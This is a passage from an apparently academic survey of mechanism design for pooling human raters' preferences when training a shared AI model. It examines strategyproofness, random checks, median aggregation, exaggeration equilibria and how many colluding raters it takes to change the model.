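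The method needs some such restriction on beliefs. If a check made honesty optimal against every possible set of reports, the combined rule would be exactly strategyproof, and by Gibbard's theorem it would have to be a trivial lottery when ranking three or more policies. Birrell and Pass use almost the same device in their impossibility proof as Núñez and Pivato use in their mechanism, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they allow for every set of reports.

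### Contested questions

Núñez and Pivato prove that regularity holds when raters expect a clear winner, meaning they believe one side leads by at least a fixed share of the pool, give or take an amount that grows more slowly than k. This doesn't cover a rater who is unsure of the lean, because that rater's uncertainty about the total lead grows in proportion to k. A second condition covers uncertainty that grows faster than k, which Núñez and Pivato suggest could arise from herding. But no belief can satisfy this condition, because they limit each rater's score for a policy to between 0 and 1, so the total lead can't exceed k.

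A rater who is unsure of the lean and thinks a tie is possible expects to be pivotal with probability on the order of 1/k, so kτ doesn't tend to zero and regularity fails. Ord's lower bound on the chance of being pivotal extends this result to any single-peaked belief about the vote share that leaves real doubt about who will win.

An earlier example shows how often the check would have to run. A voter values c at 1, a at 1/2 and b at 0, and expects 10,000 others to vote only for a or b under plurality. By lying and ranking a first instead of c, the voter gains 1/4 if a and b would otherwise tie. The voter loses 1/2 if the check draws this voter and the pair a and c, because the outcome is then a instead of c. The expected loss is q/(6k) and the expected gain is (1 − q)τ/4, so honesty is best if q/(1 − q) exceeds 1.5kτ.

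| Voter's belief about a's support among the others | Chance of a tie | How often the check must run |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Anywhere from 49% to 53% | 0.24% | 97.3% |
| Exactly 51% | 0.11% | 94.2% |
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 0.01% | 60% |
| Exactly 60% | below 10⁻⁹⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁵ |

For the voter with no idea of the split, a larger electorate doesn't help, and the check still has to run 60% of the time. At that rate, a random voter's preference over a random pair decides most outcomes, and the pooled preferences hardly matter. For the voter who is certain of a 51% share, the required rate falls to almost nothing, but only in a much larger electorate.

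The check works well in the last row, where lying gains practically nothing even without it. There, the check gives the voter a strict but weak reason to be honest. If it runs 1% of the time, lying leaves the voter worse off by about one six-millionth of the difference between the best outcome and the worst.

### Checking how strongly raters care

A check on rankings misses lies about intensity, so Núñez and Pivato use a check that involves choosing between gambles. Suppose a rater values some policy at 0.8, on a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, but reports 0.5. The check might be a choice between that policy for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst. The organiser goes by the report and picks the gamble, so the rater gets an expected 0.6 instead of 0.8.

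This method has to put every rater's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1. Welfare-maximising pooling depends on how much each rater cares relative to the others, but doubling all of a rater's utilities changes none of their choices, even between gambles, so no check can reveal whether one rater cares twice as much as another. With only two policies, the common scale reduces every report to a ranking and the pooled result to a majority vote.

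A check on a wider range of outputs could catch some lies about weights. Suppose the check offers a choice between policy a and an output with features (0.4, 0). A type 1 rater values a at 0.5 and the other output at 0.4. The false weights (1, −1) imply the opposite choice, so a type 1 rater who reports them loses 0.1 if the check draws this pair. But a rater with true weights of (0.4, 0) can report (1, 0) without risk, because both sets of weights rank all outputs in the same order.

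### A random check on a deployed model

Taken literally, the mechanism would occasionally let one rater decide which model everyone gets. A developer who retrained every week and ran the check 1% of the time would expect to run it about once every two years. Each time, every user would get whichever of two randomly drawn policies that rater preferred, even if almost everyone else disliked both. It is hard to imagine a developer going through with this, and if raters don't believe the developer would, the check gives them no reason to be honest.

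A developer could apply the check to individual responses instead. For 1% of prompts, the system would generate two candidate responses, draw a rater at random, and return the one the rater's reported weights favoured. Raters who care about the model's average behaviour would face the same incentives, since controlling 1% of responses affects average utility as much as a 1% chance of controlling all of them. In the running example with equal numbers of each type, an honest check between a and b yields average welfare of 7/16 instead of 1/2, so checking 1% of responses lowers average welfare by about 0.0006. The developer would have to keep a separate set of weights for each rater, which ordinary RLHF doesn't do.

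Some of those responses would reflect the views of a rater nobody would put in charge, such as a saboteur. The developer could limit the damage by checking only pairs in which both responses are acceptable. If rewards are linear, this check can still expose false weights, as long as the acceptable pairs differ in every feature and in enough combinations.

Raters also have to trust that the draw is random. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) suggests a way to run a random dictatorship without relying on the organiser to draw at random. Each voter submits a whole number along with their preferences, and the remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by the number of voters determines whose preferences count. This rule is no longer strategyproof, because a voter who can predict the others' numbers can choose the winner. But it has an equilibrium in which everyone reports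 honestly and at least two voters pick their numbers at random.

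## Do the worst-case results for strategic raters persist in large pools?

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an exactly strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best attainable welfare in a pool of k raters, and that one dishonest rater can ruin the result of welfare-maximising pooling, however large the pool. The first result gets worse as the pool grows, but the second assumes that the other raters care less about the outcome as their number rises.

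### What exactness costs

Their Theorem 3.5 shows that, in the worst case, any strategyproof way of learning a policy from k raters has expected average welfare at least (k − 1)/k below the best possible, on a scale where the best is about 1. Corollary 3.6 restates this as a ratio, with the method achieving at most 1/k of the optimal welfare. More data doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the developer knows every rater's reported weights exactly.

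The proof needs only four outputs and builds on the earlier reduction to voting, in which each output has its own feature. Each rater puts a weight of 1 on a favourite, slightly less than 1 on a second choice and almost 0 on everything else. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof method either always follows one fixed rater or can choose only one or two outputs. In the first case, suppose the fixed rater ranks x first and y second, while everyone else ranks y first and x last. The method picks x, which has an average welfare of 1/k, although y would give almost 1. In the second case, average welfare is close to 0 when all raters rank the outputs the method can choose third or lower.

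With 10,000 raters, the guarantee is at best one ten-thousandth of the optimum. Yet in a pool that size, a type 1 rater who expected the near-tie in the earlier example could gain only about 0.001 by lying. The exact standard therefore lowers the guarantee most in the pools where approximate standards are easiest to meet. A developer who tolerates a small gain from lying can use a rule like Birrell and Pass's, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

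### Methods that use chance

For randomised methods, Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with k raters and more than k outputs. Each rater has a different favourite, and all of them share a second choice that they like almost as much. The shared choice gives an average welfare of almost 1, and each favourite gives about 1/k. The proof treats every strategyproof randomised method as a mixture of rules that pick some rater's favourite and rules that can only choose between two outputs, so the shared choice almost never wins.

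That step doesn't follow, because a truthful rule that depends on one voter's ballot doesn't have to pick that voter's favourite, as *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) notes. Suppose the developer draws a rater at random and tosses a coin between that rater's top two outputs. Nobody can gain by lying, and in the example the shared choice wins half the time, so the rule achieves about half of the maximum welfare.

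A longer list of outputs restores the bound, at least for methods that use only rankings. Suppose each rater has r − 1 private favourites, all worth almost 1, and ranks the shared choice in place r. We can assume that the method treats all outputs alike, since averaging over every relabelling of them doesn't lower its worst-case ratio. Such a method, if strategyproof, can't give an output lower in a rater's ranking more probability than a higher one, so the output in place r gets probability at most 1/r. Average welfare is then at most about 1/k + 1/r, which approaches 1/k as r grows. This argument isn't enough for methods that also use the strength of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that nobody has explicitly described all the strategyproof methods of that kind, even for lotteries over a short list of alternatives.

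The need for so many outputs matters when the developer chooses from a fixed menu. If no policy has negative utility for anyone, picking one of M policies at random is strategyproof and achieves at least 1/M of the best welfare on average. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) gives a truthful rule whose guarantee is of order M^(−2/3), measured against a vote in which people score every option. Neither guarantee depends on the number of raters. With four policies and 10,000 raters, picking at random guarantees a quarter of the best welfare on average, while no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee more than a ten-thousandth. But a language model can produce far more responses than it has raters, so a developer who pools preferences over whole responses can't rely on a short menu.

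### One liar against everyone else

Proposition 3.4 is the result about a single liar. The weights are vectors of length at most B, and the features are vectors of length at most L. Let η be a small positive number, and let the developer choose between two policies:

φ(v) = (√(L² − 2η²), 0, 0)

φ(w) = (0, η, √(L² − η²))

Rater 1 has true weights (0, 1, 0), so w is worth η to them and v is worth nothing, which gives them a slight preference for w. Each of the other k − 1 raters has weights (B/(k − 1), 0, 0) and cares only about the first feature. If everyone is honest, v has a total score of B√(L² − 2η²), w has a total score of η, and the developer chooses v.

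No rater cares about the third feature. Rater 1 now reports (0, 0, B), putting all the permitted weight on that feature. The total for w becomes B√(L² − η²), which is just above the total for v, so w wins. Rater 1's report carries as much weight as all the others combined because their weights add up to exactly B.

With B = L = 1 and η = 0.01, the results at different pool sizes are:

| Raters | Weight of each other rater | Average welfare under v | Average welfare under w | Share of welfare kept |
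|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 1% |

The lie reduces welfare by 99% at every pool size, but the best attainable average welfare shrinks as the pool grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues put the best attainable welfare at BL − 2ε or more, where ε is their name for η. That figure is the sum of the raters' utilities, but they define welfare as the average, which makes it about BL/k. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper still refers to "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare", which is right about the fraction lost but wrong about average welfare in a large pool.

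A general bound confirms this. Suppose all the other raters are honest. One lie moves the mean weights by a vector of length at most 2B/k, and the features of any two policies differ by a vector of length at most 2L. The chosen policy scores best under the false mean, so the most it can lose under the true mean is the product of the two:

loss of average welfare ≤ 4BL/k

With B = L = 1 and 10,000 raters, a single lie can cause a loss of at most 0.0004 per rater, regardless of which policies are available.

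The lie fails if the others' weights don't shrink. Suppose each of them has weights (B, 0, 0) instead. The honest total for v is then about (k − 1)BL, and the published lie gives w only about BL. Rater 1 could do better by also pretending to dislike the first feature, but even the best report can shift the gap between the two policies by only about √2·BL. This is enough against one other rater, who contributes BL, but not against two, who contribute 2BL. So with k of at least 3 and a small η, no lie by rater 1 can make w win. If each of the others has a weight of 1% of B, a lone liar can still win in pools of up to 142 raters.

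In the original construction with 10,000 raters, the other raters are almost indifferent between v and w, picking v in about 50.0025% of comparisons. Each would have to answer roughly 40,000 comparisons before their pooled preference was as large as the expected sampling error. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming unlimited data. Real raters may well be this indifferent on some questions, but one person's report can outweigh thousands of others only on questions of this kind.

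The liar also gains little, since w is worth only η to them. When η is 0.01, the lie gains them 0.01 and destroys 99% of the welfare. A small bound on the gain from lying therefore doesn't by itself limit the share of welfare that a lie can destroy.

### A median instead of a mean

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of feature weights that best fits one rater's answers. The developer estimates each rater's weights separately and draws a confidence region around each estimate. For each feature, the developer then takes the median weight across raters, which gives a range of possible medians because each rater's weights could be anywhere in their region. The method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these medians. It assumes linear rewards, answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model,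 and comparisons that give some information about every feature. It also assumes that the developer can set the average level of each feature without affecting the others (the available policies fill a box).

Much depends on the last assumption. If the developer in the running example could set detail anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4 and warmth anywhere from 0 to 1/2, the policy with features (3/4, 1/2) would be best for both types. Type 1 would have no reason to feign a dislike of warmth, because reducing warmth would not increase detail. Raters could still disagree about whether a feature is good or bad, but the developer would then only need to consider setting that feature to its maximum or minimum.

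A median settles such disagreements without rewarding lies if the developer sees the reported weights exactly. If the median has the same sign as the rater's own weight, the rater has what they want on that feature. If it has the opposite sign, exaggerating their weight doesn't move the median, and a report in the other direction can't help.

The incentive to lie returns when the developer has to estimate weights from a limited number of answers. Consider a rater with a weight of 0.1 on warmth who answers 100 comparisons between outputs that differ by one unit of warmth. If the rater is honest, they pick the warmer output with probability 52.5%, and the estimated weight has a 31% chance of having the wrong sign. The rater can almost eliminate that risk by answering as if the weight were 1. With 10,000 comparisons, an honest rater's estimated weight would almost never have the wrong sign,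 so the rater would have almost no reason to exaggerate.

Theorem 4.1 bounds the resulting gain. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i can gain no more than

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where κᵢ is large if rater i's comparisons say little about some policy that the method might choose. The allowance ε in this guarantee comes from noise in one rater's own answers. More raters even raise it a little, through the logarithm: with d = 10 and δ = 0.05, going from 100 raters to 10,000 increases the bound by about 12%. The constant also depends on the size of the rewards. It contains a factor of about 5 if rewards can't exceed 1 in size, and about 150 if they can reach 5.

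Kleine Buening and colleagues require κᵢ to cover every policy because the other raters might report anything. If truthful reporting only has to be an equilibrium, the comparisons need to cover only the policy that honest reports would produce.

### More raters or more comparisons?

The welfare guarantee for the median method, Theorem 4.2, has two parts. If all raters are honest, then with high probability the loss of average welfare is at most

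constant × √(d · log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where the second part also includes a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first part shrinks as the pool grows, but the second grows in proportion to k unless each rater also answers more comparisons. It vanishes only if n grows faster than k²d. With ten features, k²d is 100,000 comparisons per rater in a pool of 100 and a billion in a pool of 10,000. If we ignore constants, logarithms and coverage, the bound is lowest at k = (n/4)^(1/3), so for raters who each answer 4,000 comparisons, the best pool has only ten people.

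The factor of k seems to be an artefact of the proof, which replaces the raters' estimated weights with their true weights one at a time and adds up k possible movements of the median. But if no weight moves by more than a given amount, the median can't either. When every rater's comparisons cover all the features about equally well, this argument replaces the factor of k with at most √d. The developer then needs n to be large compared with d² and d · log k, which is far less demanding.

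The first part of the bound has a more serious problem. It relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches their mean as the pool grows, which isn't true of skewed preferences. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −0.1 on warmth and 40% have a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, but in a large pool the median is almost certainly −0.1, and adding raters makes this more certain. If warmth can range from −1 to 1, the median method sets it to −1 and produces an average welfare of −0.34, while setting it to 1 would produce 0.34. The method does approach the best policy if the mean and the median have the same sign on every feature, as they do when preferences are symmetric around a nonzero mean.

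A developer with a fixed budget for labels therefore has to know which incentive they are trying to weaken.

| | Effect of more raters | Effect of more comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain from lying under welfare-maximising pooling | None, since near-ties remain possible | None, once the weights are well estimated |
| Expected gain under the same rule, for a rater unsure of the lean | Falls in proportion to 1/k | None, once the weights are well estimated |
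| Bound on the gain under the median method | Rises slightly | Falls in proportion to 1/√n |

### Later work and human preferences

Later papers mostly treat exact strategyproofness as too strong a requirement. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* cites Kleine Buening and colleagues for this point and offers a weaker equilibrium guarantee instead. In its setup, each group of raters cares only about how often the model gives the group's favourite answer. A group does best by naming that favourite truthfully, so any lies are about the answers ranked below it.

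Wojtowicz and colleagues describe their work as complementary. They study how to combine preferences that the developer already knows, and set aside the problem of estimating those preferences from noisy answers. To measure how much welfare is lost by requiring exact strategyproofness with real preferences, they fitted linear rewards to people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language model responses (2,387 annotators). Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best welfare in all four datasets. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger on average, and they prove a bound that depends on how far individual preferences lie from the average preference, not on the number of raters. In the worst-case example for randomised methods, by contrast, no two raters have the same favourite. The ratio of 1/k therefore poorly predicts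 how much welfare a developer would lose in practice, at least on questions like these.

The same 2,387 annotators show how far the published guarantee for the median method is from current practice. They answered an average of 57 comparisons each, and Wojtowicz and colleagues described the responses with 15 features. With k as the number of annotators and d as the number of features, k²d is about 85 million.

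Ordinary RLHF offers such a pool more protection than either worst-case theorem suggests, if the model again samples its answers and meets the same mix of questions as in training. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when each rater also supplies the same share of the labels on every question, the model's effect on welfare is a weighted average of the effects that each rater's reported weights would have alone. A rater can always gain by exaggerating, and a larger exaggeration always gains more. But the rater's share of the labels multiplies the whole gain. On a question where the rater values one answer above the other by z, an honest report leaves a chance of 1/(1 + e^z) of getting the worse answer from the rater's own part of the average. Even a perfect lie can recover only

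z/(1 + e^z)

which is never more than 0.28. With equal shares, the gain from lying is therefore at most 0.28/k, whatever the other raters report, so this version of RLHF is asymptotically strategyproof. For 2,387 raters with equal shares, the limit is about 0.0001.

The drawback is that the model sometimes gives the worse answer. If every rater values one answer above another by 1 and reports honestly, the model gives the worse one 27% of the time, however many raters there are.

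## Does a negligible gain from lying make raters tell the truth?

A rater who can gain at most 0.0001 by lying has little reason to lie, but may have no reason to be honest either. If lying has even a small fixed downside for the rater, that downside eventually outweighs a gain that shrinks towards zero. If lying has no downside, any gain is enough reason to lie, and when every rater acts on a tiny gain, the pooled model can change a great deal.

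### What a lie costs

Much of the work on approximate standards assumes, as Carroll states openly, that agents will be truthful if the incentive to be strategic is small enough. *Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) makes this precise by comparing the largest possible gain from lying with C, the loss a person incurs by lying. The person will stay honest as long as the gain is no larger than C. The loss could come from the effort of finding out about the other participants, the effort of working out the best lie, or moral discomfort.

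Suppose a type 1 rater would pay $1,000 to have policy b instead of policy a. In a pool of about 10,000 raters, if this rater has no idea of the lean, lying raises the chance of b by about one in 15,000, so the lie is worth about 7 cents. If the rater knows that the lean is 2/3, where a near-tie is most likely, the lie is worth about $5.60. A rater who would give up as much as a dollar to avoid lying stays honest in pools of more than about 670 when the lean is unknown, but only in pools of more than about 320,000 when it is known to be 2/3.

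The stake may also be much larger than the rater's personal gain. A rater who thinks b is worth one cent more than a to each of 100 million users has a stake of $1 million. If that rater has no idea of the lean, lying is worth about $67 in the same pool of 10,000. Leung and colleagues accept that voters may ignore small differences in expected utility, but warn that in some settings even a gain of 1/k² may be too much.

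In *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, Baharad and Neeman (2002) study scoring rules, under which a candidate gets points according to its place in each voter's ranking. They show that the chance that a few voters can change the result by lying falls in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of voters. They assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, though neighbours may have similar ones. For the Borda count with three candidates, they calculate that one voter can manipulate 22.5% of profiles when there are six other voters and 7.9% when there are 50. They conclude that if deciding how to manipulate takes even a little effort, scoring rules should work well in large groups whether or not people are honest.

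This argument is weaker for welfare-maximising pooling. A Borda voter has to know which candidate is the main rival before pushing that candidate down the ranking. A type 1 rater facing a choice between a and b needs no information about the other raters, because (1, −1) favours b more than any other report within the cap and so does at least as well as any other, whatever the others report. Only a moral reluctance to lie remains, and it may be weak. The lie changes only about 12 answers in every 100 comparisons between a and b, and none of them is plainly false, because an honest rater might have given any of them.

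Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, assume a very weak preference for honesty. A partially honest person prefers to tell the truth when it leads to an outcome at least as good as lying would, but lies if that leads to even a slightly better outcome.

In Dutta and Sen's main model, everyone knows everyone else's preferences, so people can work out whether a lie would change the outcome. In a large pool it usually wouldn't, and a partially honest rater who knew this would tell the truth, because such a rater lies only when there is something to gain. Real raters don't know whether their lie would change the outcome, so as long as they give a near-tie some chance, lying has a positive expected gain. A partially honest rater in that position would lie in any finite pool, however large, and be honest only in an infinite one.

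Dutta and Sen contrast their assumption with Matsushima's, under which every lie lowers the liar's utility by a small amount. That loss deters lying in a large pool because it stays the same while the gain from lying shrinks. Expecting honesty therefore requires assuming that raters dislike lying for its own sake, by an amount that doesn't fall as the pool grows.

### When everyone exaggerates

Suppose instead that raters lose nothing by lying. Type 1 raters then report (1, −1) and type 2 raters report (−1, 1). Each type 1 report adds 3/4 to b's total lead over a, and each type 2 report subtracts 3/4, so b wins whenever type 1 raters are in the majority. Welfare-maximising pooling has become a majority vote, in which the strength of raters' preferences no longer matters.

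If everyone were honest, b would win only if the type 1 share exceeded two thirds. When the share is between one half and two thirds, exaggeration therefore changes the winner from a to b, although a has higher average welfare. At 60%, average welfare is 0.50 under a and 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 under b, whatever the number of raters.

With 10,000 raters and a type 1 share of 60%, honest reports put option a ahead by 0.05 per rater, and exaggerated reports put option b ahead by 0.15. No single rater can overturn either result, so nobody can gain by lying when everyone else is honest, or by telling the truth when everyone else exaggerates. But in both cases, a rater who has any doubt about the result does better to exaggerate.

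The winner can change even if only some raters exaggerate. When 60% of raters are type 1, b wins once slightly more than a quarter of each type exaggerate. The outcome also depends on which raters exaggerate.

| Who exaggerates | Type 1 share above which b wins | Largest loss of average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% | 0 |
| A quarter of each type | 60% | 0.05 |
| Everyone | 50% | 0.125 |
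| All of type 1, none of type 2 | 40% | 0.20 |
| All of type 2, none of type 1 | 75% | 0.0625 |

The largest loss occurs when one side exaggerates and the other is honest. Lubin and Parkes describe a test for rules applied to pools that mix honest and strategic people. A rule passes if no strategyproof rule does better in every case when everyone is strategic, and if it does better than every strategyproof rule when some people are honest. Welfare-maximising pooling fails this test. If type 1 raters are 45% of the pool and only they exaggerate, b wins with an average welfare of about 0.34, whereas a majority vote, which is strategyproof with two policies, would have chosen a and given 0.50.

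### Why the best lie is an extreme one

When there are more than two policies, the best lie depends on which of them might tie. Let wⱼₗ measure how likely the rater thinks it is that policies j and l will be nearly tied for first place. In a large pool, one report shifts the scores so little that its effect on each policy's chance of winning is roughly proportional to the shift. The part of the rater's expected utility that depends on the report θ′ᵢ is then proportional to

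Σ wⱼₗ · [θᵢ · (φⱼ − φₗ)] · [θ′ᵢ · (φⱼ − φₗ)]

where φⱼ stands for the features of policy j and the sum runs over all pairs of policies. The first bracket is how much the rater prefers j to l, and the second is how much the report favours j over l.

The expression is linear in each reported weight, so the rater can't do better than to set every weight to 1 or −1. If the likely ties are between policies that differ in only one feature, the rater keeps the true sign of each weight and exaggerates its size. If more detail tends to come with less warmth, as it does between a and b, a rater who slightly likes warmth may do best to report disliking it.

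*Overstating* reaches a similar conclusion about elections in which voters can express how strongly they feel. In equilibria of large elections with several candidates, strategic voters overstate their preferences, so different voting rules have the same equilibria. *Preference Intensity Representation* gives a condition for this equivalence among rules that add up points. It calls a ballot extremal if the ballot doesn't resemble an abstention and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. Two point-adding rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale.

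For example, suppose one rule lets voters rate each candidate from 0 to 10 and another lets them only approve or disapprove. Every rating ballot is a mixture of ballots that use only 0 and 10, so the finer scale makes no difference to strategic voters. Similarly, if a developer let raters mark a response as slightly better or much better and added up the answers, strategic raters in a large pool would have no reason to choose "slightly".

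The equivalence fails in small electorates, where one ballot can shift the scores enough to make the linear approximation inaccurate, and a moderate ballot may be best. Even there, *Overstating* finds that adding grades doesn't greatly change which candidates can win.

Exaggeration also weakens the case for preferring averaging to the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. In the earlier example of skewed preferences, averaging does better only if raters are honest. The median method gave an average welfare of −0.34, while averaging honest reports gave 0.34. If everyone exaggerates, the 60% who slightly dislike warmth report −1 and the 40% who like it report 1. The mean is then −0.2, so averaging sets warmth to its minimum, as the median method does, and average welfare is again −0.34.

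### Small gains that add up

A rule can meet the strongest of the large-pool standards and still produce a very different result when everyone is strategic. The earlier averaging rule sets the length of a model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the average of raters' requests. It is asymptotically strategyproof and also meets the standard in *Threshold Strategy-Proofness*.

Suppose 10,000 raters choose an answer length on a scale from 0 to 1, where 60% want 0.1 and 40% want 0.5. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.26. If they are strategic, those who want 0.5 ask for 1 and those who want 0.1 ask for 0, which makes the average 0.40. This is an equilibrium because the raters who want 0.5 would still like longer answers and the rest would still like shorter ones, but neither group can ask for anything more extreme. Each rater has moved the average by less than 0.0001, but together they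 have moved it by 0.14.

When raters have many different ideals, the equilibrium is roughly the length x at which a share x of the raters wants longer answers. It therefore depends on the limits of the scale, which are unrelated to what raters want. If the developer let raters ask for lengths up to 2, the honest average in the example would still be 0.26, but the strategic average would rise to 0.50.

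Regularised policies have the same weakness. With β = 0.1 and 10,000 raters, neither type in the running example can gain more than about 0.00003 by lying. If 60% of raters are type 1, the model produces b 38% of the time when everyone is honest and 82% of the time when everyone exaggerates.

Regularisation also removes the honest equilibrium that exists without it, because raters then gain slightly from exaggerating even when the result isn't close. They all tell the truth if each rater's aversion to lying exceeds 0.00003, and they all exaggerate if they have no such aversion. So although the developer's bound on the incentive to lie is very small, the model's behaviour still depends on whether raters have even a slight aversion to lying.

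Exaggeration can help when raters agree. Under the equal-shares version of ordinary RLHF described earlier, if all raters value one answer 1 unit more than another and respond honestly, they get the worse answer 27% of the time. If they all responded as if the difference were enormous, they would almost never get it. When raters disagree, the same exaggeration means each rater's share of the average always goes to that rater's favourite. The result is random dictatorship, which ignores how strongly raters prefer an answer but can't be manipulated any further.

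### Bounding incentives one person at a time

*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* objects that agent-by-agent bounds don't ensure that telling the truth is exactly optimal for any positive fraction of people, and that even if only a small fraction lie, the outcome may be far from what theory predicts.

The paper's alternative, uniform strategyproofness, requires that, whatever people's preferences are, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε over the rule's own random draw that nobody can gain by lying. Asymptotic strategyproofness, by contrast, allows everyone to have a small gain from lying all the time.

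The paper achieves this in markets for bundles of goods, such as course schedules, by rounding the number of people who submitted each possible report up to the next point on a grid with a random starting point. The organiser calculates prices from the rounded numbers, so one person's lie rarely affects the prices.

We can apply the same idea to a shared model. Suppose 6,000 raters report one set of weights and 4,000 report another, no other reports are possible, and the grid points are 200 apart. A rater who switches reports changes each count by one, which alters a rounded count only if a grid point lies right beside the true count. Across both counts and both directions of switching, there are four such positions, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of containing a grid point. So there is at least a 98% chance that no rater can change the rounded counts by switching. This figure depends on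 the spacing, not the size of the pool. In a larger pool, the developer can widen the spacing and still have a smaller rounding error relative to the total.

The guarantee means less for a shared model than for a course market, where a student who lies may still end up with a worse schedule. If a rater's report doesn't change the rounded counts, the rater gets the same model whether they lie or tell the truth. So even when everyone exaggerates, no rater gains by switching to honesty. The random checks that Núñez and Pivato propose would make honesty the better choice, at least over lies that the checks can expose.

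### What people do in auctions, schools and courses

The field evidence Azevedo and Budish review suggests that people respond to the size of the gain from lying. In auctions of government securities, bidders shade their bids considerably when winners pay what they bid, but hardly at all when all winners pay the same price. Under the Boston mechanism for school places, some parents strategically rank a relatively unpopular school high. Others waste their top choices on popular schools they can't get into, and a few end up with none of the schools they asked for.

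Business schools provide similar evidence. Students who bid points for courses misreport what they want, which lowers welfare, and some get none of the courses they bid for. Harvard Business School used a draft, in which students took turns choosing courses. Budish and Cantillon had data on both stated and true preferences there, and found that students misreported and that welfare was lower than if everyone had been honest. Welfare was also lower than if everyone had lied optimally, because some students lied badly.

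All these cases of misreporting occurred under rules that aren't strategyproof in the large. People seem to be mostly honest when lying benefits only those who can affect the price, as in the uniform-price auctions. This somewhat supports Carroll's premise.

The auction evidence is weak support for the claim that raters of a shared model will tell the truth. Both bidders and raters gain a negligible amount from lying, but the honest bidders also had something to lose by it, and the raters may not.

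Incentives don't fully explain behaviour even in exactly strategyproof systems. Azevedo and Budish cite a survey in which some medical graduates misreported their preferences in the system that assigns them to hospitals, although honesty was their best strategy. One likely reason is that they misunderstood the system. In laboratory experiments, people misreported much less when it was obvious why honesty was best. A developer would find it hard to give raters of a shared model an equally good explanation. Telling them that no single report will change the model gives them no reason to lie, but it also implies that lying won't hurt them.

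None of this evidence concerns people who rate AI outputs. A developer could test for exaggeration by telling a random half of a group that their answers will each train their own personal model, and the other half that their answers will be pooled. In the first half, a rater who feigns a dislike of warmth may get a model that is colder and less detailed than they would like. If stated opinions about warmth were further apart in the pooled half, exaggeration would be the likely explanation.

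## How many raters must lie together to change the model?

Raters who can't change the model alone may be able to do so by agreeing to lie together. The bounds so far limit what one rater can gain while everyone else's reports stay fixed, so we can infer little from them about groups. How large the group must be depends on how far ahead the leading policy is and on how much further a lie moves the result than an honest report would.

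### A bloc in the running example

With equal numbers of each type, honest reports put a ahead by 1/8 in average score. Each type 1 rater who reports (1, −1) cuts that lead by 1/(2k), so B liars put b ahead if

B/(2k) > 1/8, or B > k/4

The bloc therefore has to include more than a quarter of all raters, or more than half of the type 1 raters. It takes 11 liars among 40 raters and 2,501 among 10,000. Each member then gains 1/4, each type 2 rater loses 1/2, and average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

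Such a bloc is hard to assemble, because the first 2,499 recruits gain nothing unless others follow. In a bloc of exactly 2,501, each member has a good reason to keep lying, since a single return to the truth would cause a tie. In a bloc of 3,000, no single member can change the result, so anyone who even slightly dislikes lying has a reason to leave. Type 2 raters who expect the bloc can also respond by reporting (−1, 1). If they all do, a's lead doubles to 1/4, and even a bloc of every type 1 rater can only force a tie.

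With regularisation, a single rater gains almost nothing by lying, but a large bloc can still change the model. In a pool of 10,000 raters with β = 0.1, 2,500 who lie together raise the probability of b from 22% to 50%, and each gains 0.07.

A limit on one rater's influence also limits a group's influence, but more weakly. If one report can move the policy's probabilities by at most ξ, then B reports can move them by at most Bξ, because we can change the reports one at a time and add up the moves. Here one lie moves the probability of b by at most 0.000125, so 2,500 lies can move it by at most about 0.31. The actual change is 0.28.

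### Zero, √k, k or never

The threshold of a quarter applies only to an even split. If a share p of the raters is type 1, the bloc must exceed 1 − 3p/2 of the pool. The table shows the consequences when each rater is independently type 1 with a given probability.

| Chance that a rater is type 1 | Liars needed among 10,000 | Liars needed among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 66.7% | 0 half the time, otherwise typically 48 | 0 half the time, otherwise typically 480 |
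| 60% | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| 50% | about 2,500 | about 250,000 |
| 30% | impossible | impossible |

In the first row, b wins without any lies. In the last row, b would lose even if every type 1 rater lied, and nobody else wants b to win.

Xia proves in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* that these are the only patterns that can occur under a very wide class of rules. If the number of alternatives is fixed and the votes are independent draws from one distribution, then in a large electorate of k voters, the number of votes that someone must change to get a desired result is almost certainly zero, of order √k, of order k, or infinite. The theorem covers rules that convert each ballot into whole-number scores, add them up, and pick the winner from the order of the totals. Plurality, the Borda count and the single transferable vote work this way, as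 does welfare-maximising pooling in the running example once we multiply the scores by four. The theorem also applies to bribing voters and to adding or deleting votes.

The expected totals determine which case applies. Two totals with the same expected value differ only by chance, by an amount of order √k, while totals with different expected values differ by an amount proportional to k. If reversing some of the chance differences produces the desired winner, the manipulator needs about √k votes. Otherwise the manipulator needs a fixed share of all votes, unless no combination of the available changes works, in which case the number is infinite.

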